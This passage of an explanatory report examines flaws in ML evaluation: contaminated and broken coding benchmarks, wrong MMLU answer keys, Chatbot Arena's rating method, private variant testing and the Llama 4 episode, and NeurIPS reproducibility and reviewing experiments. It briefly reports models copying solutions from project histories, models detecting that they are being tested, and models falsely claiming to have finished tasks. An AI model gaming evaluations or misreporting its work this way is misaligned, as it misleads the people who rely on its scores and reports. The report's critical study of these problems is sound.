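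This proves that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the six-month gain from 74.9% to 80.9% that OpenAI had called slow progress. Some of the solutions to those tasks may have been lucky guesses about what the tests checked for.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, in which an estimated 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according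 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Wrong answers and possible remedies

Faulty questions matter more as models improve, because an error in one question out of a hundred can decide the ranking when several models score above 95%. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has been in use for years, but researchers were still finding mistakes in it in December 2026. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and found that the official answers to 63 of 69 disputed questions were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score no more than 98.8% on this set, lower than a model that had memorised all the official answers.

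One remedy, which OpenAI now favours, is to write new questions and keep them private, but then outsiders cannot check them for faults. Zhang and colleagues compromised with GSM1k by keeping the problems secret at first and promising to publish them by June 2025 at the latest. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that designers prepare for contamination from the start and acknowledge the limits of reusing old datasets.

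Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include the results of any audits, checks for leaked answers, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the tasks do not state, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could exclude the 82 faulty tasks. This would remove the known faults but not the contamination, since models may also have memorised solutions to the remaining tasks.

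## Chatbot Arena, Llama 4 and private testing

A leaderboard is harder to contaminate if it has no fixed questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started one in 2023 called Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a detailed criticism of the Arena, reports that by spring 2025 it had collected about 3 million votes and become the standard public ranking of chatbots.

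### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure of quality, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The Arena chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to ratings with R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

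P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 in 64% of votes. With a gap of 10 points, the higher-rated model should win only 51.4%.

The Arena can compare two models that have never faced each other. A model rated 1,400, for example, should beat one rated 1,200 in 76% of votes. The comparison works only if a chain of shared opponents connects the two models and visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions.

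The ratings are estimates, with a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes for evenly matched models, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The Arena allows for this by making a model's rank one plus the number of models rated higher by more than the margin of error, so several models can share a rank.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second in the Arena. This confused users, who found it worse than several models ranked below it, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

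Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. The ranked model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "optimized for conversationality", and its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta had disclosed this in a note on its website. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the Arena wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it placed 32nd.

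The votes were genuine, and second place was probably a fair result for the experimental version. But users could not download that version.

### Private variants

Singh and colleagues published their paper at the end of the same month. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclosed this. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. The organisers then told them that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once under code names.

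To count these models, the researchers ran a script that joined 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. The Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the ratings. The researchers found 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Some smaller companies had only one, and university laboratories had none.

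The count depends on the models' answers about their own identity, which are sometimes wrong. For example, several of the Arena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, revealed their identity four times or fewer. Even without those seven, Meta would have had twice as many models as Google. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but still reports that one company tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

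In its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena did not dispute the number but denied favouring anyone. It wrote that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state in future that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

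The more serious complaint was that a company saw the score of every variant it tested, while the public saw only the score of the one it released. The Arena first answered that publishing scores only for released models stopped companies from simply reporting their highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that a company could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the company had dropped.

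### The best of 27

Picking the highest of several noisy ratings inflates the result, just as picking the best of several runs inflates a reasoning score. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest rating will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true rating, or about 13 points.

If the company releases that variant, the variant collects new votes, and its luck probably won't continue. After another 9,000 votes, the first 3,000 make up a quarter of the total, so the 13 extra points shrink to about three. The Arena made this argument in its reply, where it estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and said it would fall to zero as new votes came in.

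Singh and colleagues had estimated a much larger gain using a simulation. They drew the true ratings of a company's variants at random around an average of 1,200, and the best of ten was about 100 points above that average. The Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of these ratings arbitrarily and that the result had nothing to do with its own data. This is a fair objection. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require the true ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the amended version of May 2025 reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants in the same simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the 100 points still in the main text.

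For equal variants, the same appendix estimates a boost of 17.7 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. This is close to the Arena's figure of 11, so the two sides mostly agree about the effect of luck but disagree about what to call the rest of the gain.

Variants usually differ because companies train them on different data or with different settings. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, in addition to the noise of 6.3. The best score will be about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real preference among voters and would remain if new votes were collected. The Arena considers this good, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a company that is allowed to test 27 variants will outrank an equally good company that tests one. The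 winning variant may also be better only at pleasing Arena voters, who, Willison notes, tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing, entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different code names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The Arena complained that they had left out the margins of error, which were about 27 points for one copy and 20 for the other, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise by keeping the higher score. If these were the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies, each with a margin of 27 points, would score about 28 points too high on average.

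They then entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The experiment cannot show how much of that gap was real, because it tested only one pair and the paper gives no margins of error.

### Shares of battles and questions

Some companies' models also appeared in far more battles than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 battles that the script joined, and on another day an unreleased Google model took part in 52 of 152. The highest daily share for any model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Comparing each company's busiest day exaggerates the usual gap, especially for companies that entered many models, but the gap is still much too large to be chance.

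The Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it discloses this in its policy. Singh and colleagues preferred a rule that the organisers had proposed in an earlier paper. Under that rule, the Arena would choose the pairs of models whose win rates it was least sure of, which would make the ratings more accurate for the same number of votes.

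Each battle also gives a company data. The Arena sends the visitor's question to both models, so a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep every question the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Based on the number of battles each company's models had appeared in, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had an estimated 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading university and non-profit laboratories.

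The Arena said that Singh and colleagues had claimed open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, but that open models made up 40.9% in its official statistics. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only the 41 *fully open-source* models, which have permissive licences. Another 83 models, including Llama and Google's Gemma, are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them but under more restrictive licences. The amended version of the paper makes this distinction and gives the open-weight models 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.5%, close to the Arena's figure.

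These totals also depend on how many models each group entered. Of the 243 models in the study, about 119 were proprietary, and they received 61.4% of the data. Their advantage per model is clear, but smaller than the company totals suggest. The average proprietary model got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one.

### Training on Arena questions

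The questions are useful because some of them recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A company with many of one month's questions therefore has a rough idea of what visitors will ask the next month.

To measure how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each copy with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions that the organisers had taken from the Arena. A version of GPT-4o judged the answers. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, and the abstract of the May version reported gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution".

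The Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so a gain on it is weak evidence of a gain in the real Arena. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But that correlation comes from comparing many ordinary models, and could easily be weaker for a model trained specifically on this kind of question. Singh and colleagues now state in the NeurIPS abstract that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard.

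It is also unclear whether the gain is overfitting. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable. But a model that gets better at answering the kinds of questions people ask a chatbot is more useful to those people. The experiment is good evidence that the data are valuable, and therefore that it matters who gets them.

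### Retired models

The Arena's software listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, with ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The Arena had retired, officially or without notice, 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. Because most models in every group were retired, the lack of notice was a bigger problem than the difference between the groups.

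Retirement can distort the ratings because a retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from this change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models answering questions that gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. But they had made the models' abilities differ sharply between the two tasks. One model lost to another 90% of the time on the first task and beat it 80% of the time on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can cause ranking errors, but not that the Arena's published rankings contained them.

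The Arena did not contest this part of the paper. It agreed to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to list them publicly from 15 June 2025.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since 30 April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before its model is publicly available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one.

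Companies may still test several unreleased variants under code names, "subject to our system's constraints". The Arena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw a variant at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. The Arena adopted neither proposal, and its policy does not require companies to disclose how many variants they tested. However, once testing of a public model starts, nobody can stop it, and the Arena publishes the score.

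The main safeguard is now the label "preliminary". In its 2025 reply, the Arena planned to mark a score as provisional only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously before release, and the label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, though the Arena gives no number. The fresh votes should remove most of the luck. But a rating may count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is 11 points and the best of 27 equal variants would be rated 22 points too high. The label matters most around a model's launch, when the score gets the most publicity.

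The Arena still shows new and leading models more often, but now says it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The Arena still shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. In its 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard starting that July. In its 2026 policy, it promises "a fraction of the data", which it says is enough for anyone to audit the rankings.

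### The Arena as a business

The Arena became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 episode, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses a detailed analysis of a model's strengths and weaknesses, based on feedback from the Arena's users, with examples they can trace. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), which says that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard.

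Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In its October announcement, the Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. It has added a ranking for this purpose, based on how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth.

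The Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This isn't evidence that it favours them, and its customers would have little use for a leaderboard that people had stopped trusting. But critics complained in 2025 that large companies could learn more from the Arena than anyone else could, and it now sells detailed feedback. Outsiders could judge the effect on the rankings more easily if the Arena published the number of variants behind each score, as Willison suggested in 2025.

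## The reproducibility checklist and the reproduction track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has tried to make papers easier to check. In 2019 it began asking authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist and share their code, and it backed a challenge in which researchers repeat other people's experiments.

### Re-running, reimplementing and testing on new data

The easiest way to check a result is to run the authors' code on their data. This can expose a misreported number or a missing setting, but a bug in the code will produce the same wrong answer. A second team can instead write its own code from the description in the paper, which can expose bugs and steps the authors forgot to mention. Or it can test the claim on new data, as Recht and colleagues did with new photographs for ImageNet. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another, as when the ImageNet classifiers reached their published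 scores on the old images but not on the new ones.

Researchers use "reproducing" a result to mean several things, and their definitions of more precise terms conflict. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) call a result "replicable" if it holds on new data with the same analysis. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicable" for a result that another team can get by writing its own code, possibly with new data.

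Re-running the same code can fail to reproduce a result even when no one has done anything wrong. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites a study in which 16 identical training runs of one small network ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

### Reinforcement learning and the 255 papers

Much of the early concern about reproducibility came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In 2018 Peter Henderson, Joelle Pineau and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*. They used one algorithm ten times to train a simulated animal to run, changing only the random seed, then split the ten results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. Many papers in the field relied on five training runs or fewer, so some of their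 reported improvements could have been due to chance.

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers 255 papers whose methods Edward Raff tried to implement between 2012 and 2017, many of them for a software library, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. By this standard, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

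Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest association was with readability, measured by how many times Raff had to read the paper to finish an implementation. Raff reproduced every paper that took only one reading, though this is partly circular, since people reread a paper when its method is hard to implement. Papers that stated their settings were reproduced more often, and papers with many equations per page less often. Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster. Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a significant difference. With 26 tests, one or two features would probably look significant by chance, and the results for equations and tables are the weakest of the ten.

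Raff also wrote to authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Help from authors probably matters, but Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to answer. Raff seems to have written mostly about difficult papers, since he reproduced 139 of the other 205 (68%) without contacting their authors.

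The study had one implementer, Raff, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it, which may have removed some failures. A failed reproduction also doesn't mean that the original result was false. Raff rarely suspected false results, and mostly blamed unclear notation, missing steps and unstated settings. One successful reproduction took four and a half years. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites another survey, of 400 papers from two AI conferences, in which no paper documented everything needed to repeat the work. If missing detail is the main problem, asking authors for it is a sensible remedy.

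### The 2019 programme

NeurIPS tried the checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers. In 2019 it made the checklist compulsory, both at submission and for the final version. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and could add a comment. For a method, the items included a clear description and a link to the code. For a theorem, they included the assumptions and a complete proof. The longest part covered experiments, and asked whether the paper gave:

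- how the authors divided the data into training, validation and test sets, and what data they excluded;
- the range of settings they tried, and how they chose among them;
- the exact number of evaluation runs;
- clearly defined error bars, and the average and variation of the results;
- the computing equipment they used.

For 97% of submissions, authors said they had described their method clearly, and for 87%, they said they had defined their measures. But for 36%, they answered that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so most of that 36% probably contained experiments.

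Under the new code policy, NeurIPS expected code but did not require it. The policy covered only accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, and authors had until the deadline for final versions to submit their code. They could leave out confidential data and proprietary libraries. They could also submit a rewritten version of the program instead of the one that had produced their results, so running the published code did not always repeat the original experiment.

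Companies had objected that their software was proprietary, and others had argued that outsiders could not afford to re-run the largest experiments. Pineau and colleagues replied that most papers from industry came with code by the final deadline, and that other groups had reproduced even very large systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, within months.

Reviewers made some use of the code and the checklist. They reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished the authors had provided code. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

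### Whether the checklist made the difference

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. NeurIPS introduced the compulsory checklist and the code policy together, so we cannot tell from this rise alone which of them mattered. ICML is a rough comparison, because it had a code policy in 2019 but did not adopt a version of the checklist until 2020.

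| Conference | Checklist | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Trial, final versions only | Allowed | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | No | Strongly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Compulsory | Expected | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing at ICML rose most of the way to the NeurIPS figure without a checklist, while NeurIPS in 2018 had a trial checklist and much less code sharing. So the code policies, or a general trend towards sharing, probably explain more of the rise than the checklist does. However, three conferences in different years are weak evidence, and the 2018 trial came too late to influence how authors did their research.

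Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers. Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores, and papers submitted with code also scored higher, but careful authors may both write better papers and share their code. A conference could test the checklist's effect by giving it to a random half of its authors, but none appears to have done so.

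The rise in code sharing may not have lasted. For *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) used a language model to find code links in accepted papers, then tried to download the code. By their count, 38% of NeurIPS papers had usable training or test code in 2021, 51% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The share with training code, which is needed to repeat the whole experiment, fell from 47% in 2024 to 36% in 2025.

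These figures are not comparable with the 74.4% for 2019, because Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only code that they could still download. Many links were dead or led to an almost empty page, and some authors had promised "code coming soon" a year or more earlier.

### Checking the answers

NeurIPS still requires a checklist, which now also covers ethics and social impact. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, which gives authors less reason to lie. But *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* argues that an author who invented the results could still answer "yes" to every question.

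In 2024, NeurIPS authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before they submitted their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, gave GPT-4 the full text of each paper and asked it about one checklist answer at a time. Only the submitting authors saw the feedback. The assistant checked 234 submissions, some of them repeat versions of the same paper.

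About 70% of the 63 authors who completed the surveys found the feedback useful, and about the same number planned to change something. But in every submission, the assistant asked for improvements on at least 8 of the 15 answers that the 2024 checklist required, and in over half of the submissions it did so on 12 or more. So many objections give authors little idea of which answers are wrong. Of 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. In one case the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

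The feedback also improved the checklists more than the papers. Fourteen authors said they would write better justifications for their answers, while six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Goldberg and colleagues found that a dishonest author could get a more lenient assessment by having an AI rewrite the justifications, without changing the paper.

GPT-4 could only compare pieces of text, but by 2026 AI agents could also run the code. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an agent to check 36 accepted papers at a smaller conference, STAI-X. For every table and figure of results, authors stated which command would reproduce it, what output to expect and how much the numbers might vary. They also declared whether a reader could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at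 all. The agent tested these statements, and people reviewed the problems it reported before sending them to the authors.

The agent successfully checked 48 of the 133 tables and figures. It requested no correction or explanation for 68 of the other 85, for example because the authors had already declared that the data were private or the experiment took too long to run. It did request one for the remaining 17 and for three of the successful checks. These 20 problems were in ten papers and included missing code, programs that crashed, and differences between the code and the paper. The authors addressed all 20, which the conference required before publication, but some results remained unverified.

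More than a quarter of the papers had at least one problem that the authors needed to fix or explain. The audit still relied partly on the authors' own statements. When Dong and colleagues repeated it on the ten papers with blank checklists, the agent inspected different code and made different requests, so these statements can lead the agent to miss a problem as well as to find one. Auditors also make mistakes. The organisers of a similar project on ICML 2026 papers withdrew an accusation after finding that they had compared running times in different units.

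No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared NeurIPS checklist answers with the papers' code on this scale.

### Data leakage

Some errors survive a truthful checklist and working code. *Data leakage* occurs when information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model during training or tuning. In a 2023 survey in the journal *Patterns*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields that use machine learning, including medicine and political science. The errors affected 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted them into eight types, which fall into three groups:

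- **Poor separation of training and test data.** The researchers have no separate test set, prepare both sets together, choose the predictors using both, or have duplicate records in both.
- **Illegitimate predictors.** The model uses something that gives away the answer. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure might know which patients take drugs for it.
- **The wrong test data.** The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict, the two sets contain related records (such as two scans of one patient), or the test set is a biased sample of the cases that matter.

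Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars. Several studies had claimed that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. These studies contained leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not do meaningfully better.

One error was to fill in missing values in the training and test data together. Software usually estimates a missing value from similar records. If the data it uses include which countries went to war, the filled-in values contain information about the outcome, and a flexible model can learn to use it.

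Researchers who made this mistake could truthfully say they had described how they divided and prepared the data. Anyone who re-ran their code would get the same inflated score. Sharing code and data still helps, because it allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find the errors. They proposed a form on which researchers must argue that their study is free of each type of leakage.

Nineteen researchers later produced REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* objects to both REFORMS and the NeurIPS checklist because dishonest authors can fill them in too. This is true, but most data leakage is probably accidental, and a specific question may prompt an honest author to check for it.

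### From class project to conference track

Pineau started the reproduction challenge at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to repeat its results and wrote a report. Most were students doing the work as a course project. For the NeurIPS 2019 edition, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about an eighth of those accepted. Reviewers assessed 84 reports and chose a few for *ReScience*, a journal of replications. Pineau and colleagues declined to turn the reports into a single success rate, because most reports supported some of a paper's claims more than others.

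*CORE-Bench* (2024) counts 44 reports from the 2022 edition, 28 of them about papers with all their code and data available. In ten of those 28, researchers could reproduce the original only partly. Many researchers had to repair the code first, because it contained errors or depended on outdated software.

The organisers gradually made reproducing papers more rewarding. In 2023 the challenge moved from *ReScience* to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal. In 2025 it had its own conference at Princeton, and in 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS. In its announcement of the track, NeurIPS explains that reproductions do badly when papers are judged on novelty, as they usually are, because they offer no new method or record score.

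NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers reproducibility studies of work published since 2025 at leading machine-learning venues. NeurIPS welcomes confirmations and failures equally, along with studies that extend a claim to new settings or use AI to repeat experiments. Papers had to pass review at TMLR by 30 September 2026, after which a committee checked only that they suited the track. NeurIPS scheduled the announcement of accepted papers for 7 October and their presentation for its Sydney meeting from 6 to 13 December.

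Using TMLR spares the conference another round of full reviews and gives authors time to revise. But NeurIPS does not include these papers in its proceedings, so a researcher who reproduces a NeurIPS paper gets a place at the conference without a NeurIPS publication.

### A track for refutations

A reproducible result can still mislead. Batch normalisation, for example, reliably speeds up training, whether or not the explanation for it is correct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, therefore proposed a track for any kind of criticism, including of a paper's assumptions or its interpretation of its results. The criticised authors would take part in the review.

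Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences have no good way to correct a paper after accepting it. Conferences cannot force authors to withdraw a paper, and they have no procedure for attaching a correction. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their claims and the authors can ignore them. One researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

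In another case, a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that a method for compressing training data also protected privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.

Several of the examples are disputes in which Schaeffer and colleagues were the critics, and they admit that each story probably has another side. That is a reason to have independent reviewers judge such disputes. The harder problem may be finding them, since the proposal also describes a shortage of qualified reviewers.

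Participants in a 2019 NeurIPS workshop had already suggested a separate track for papers that analyse a group of earlier papers, according to *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020). They also wanted researchers to publish second thoughts about their own work, but worried that admitting mistakes could hurt junior researchers' careers. The new reproduction track accepts studies of groups of papers, but only if they are about reproducibility.

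### Negative results as a contribution type

In 2026 NeurIPS also began asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but apply different standards. For example, they should not mark down a theory paper for having no experiments.

NeurIPS tells reviewers that a paper reporting a negative result must explain the result through deeper analysis, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict something that many of them believe. An experiment that did not turn out as the authors hoped is not enough by itself. The paper does not have to offer a solution. One example NeurIPS (2026) gives is the 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which argued that the standard explanations of why models work on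 new data could not account for neural networks.

This may help authors who overturn a common belief, but it will not do much about unpublished failures. The pre-registration workshops accepted plans before anyone knew the results, whereas a reviewer of a negative result must ask whether it is surprising. Palm and colleagues' finding that their simulated walkers never learned to walk would probably not qualify. The reproduction track does not require surprise, but it accepts a failed experiment only if the experiment tested an already published claim.

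## Reviewing the same papers twice: the NeurIPS experiments and later estimates

Whether a finding seems surprising enough to publish depends partly on who reviews it. NeurIPS has twice measured how much the choice of reviewers matters by sending some submissions to two separate committees. Other researchers have since tried to estimate this from public review scores, without a second committee.

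### The 2014 experiment

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole process twice, with at least three reviewers each time, and its authors answered both sets of reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Before the results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median guess in a public forecast was about 30%.

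Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, about as often as people had expected. But many researchers were surprised that about half of the accepted papers would have been different with different reviewers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted.

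If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers and disagree on a share *d*, about half of the disagreements are papers that the first accepted and the second rejected. The share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would reject is therefore d/(2a). In 2014 that was 43/87, or 49%. Much of the discussion at the time used the whole conference's acceptance rate of 22.5% instead of the committees' own rate of 26%. That gives 58% for the same disagreement, so some accounts of the experiment report a higher figure.

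Two committees that accepted papers at random would disagree on a fraction 2a(1 − a) of them, where a is the acceptance rate. This is 35% when a is 22.5% and 39% when a is 26%. The real committees disagreed less than that, but still on many papers. The figure of one half is imprecise because it comes from fewer than 50 accepted papers per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a second review.

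### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more random. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. Unlike in 2014, when the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, the programme chairs told none of the committees, and they disguised the copies by giving them the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions.

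The analysis covers 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 and both rejected 462. They disagreed on 203, and authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing their reviews. The table compares the results of the two experiments with those expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rates.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Average acceptance rate of the committees | 26.2% | 22.7% |
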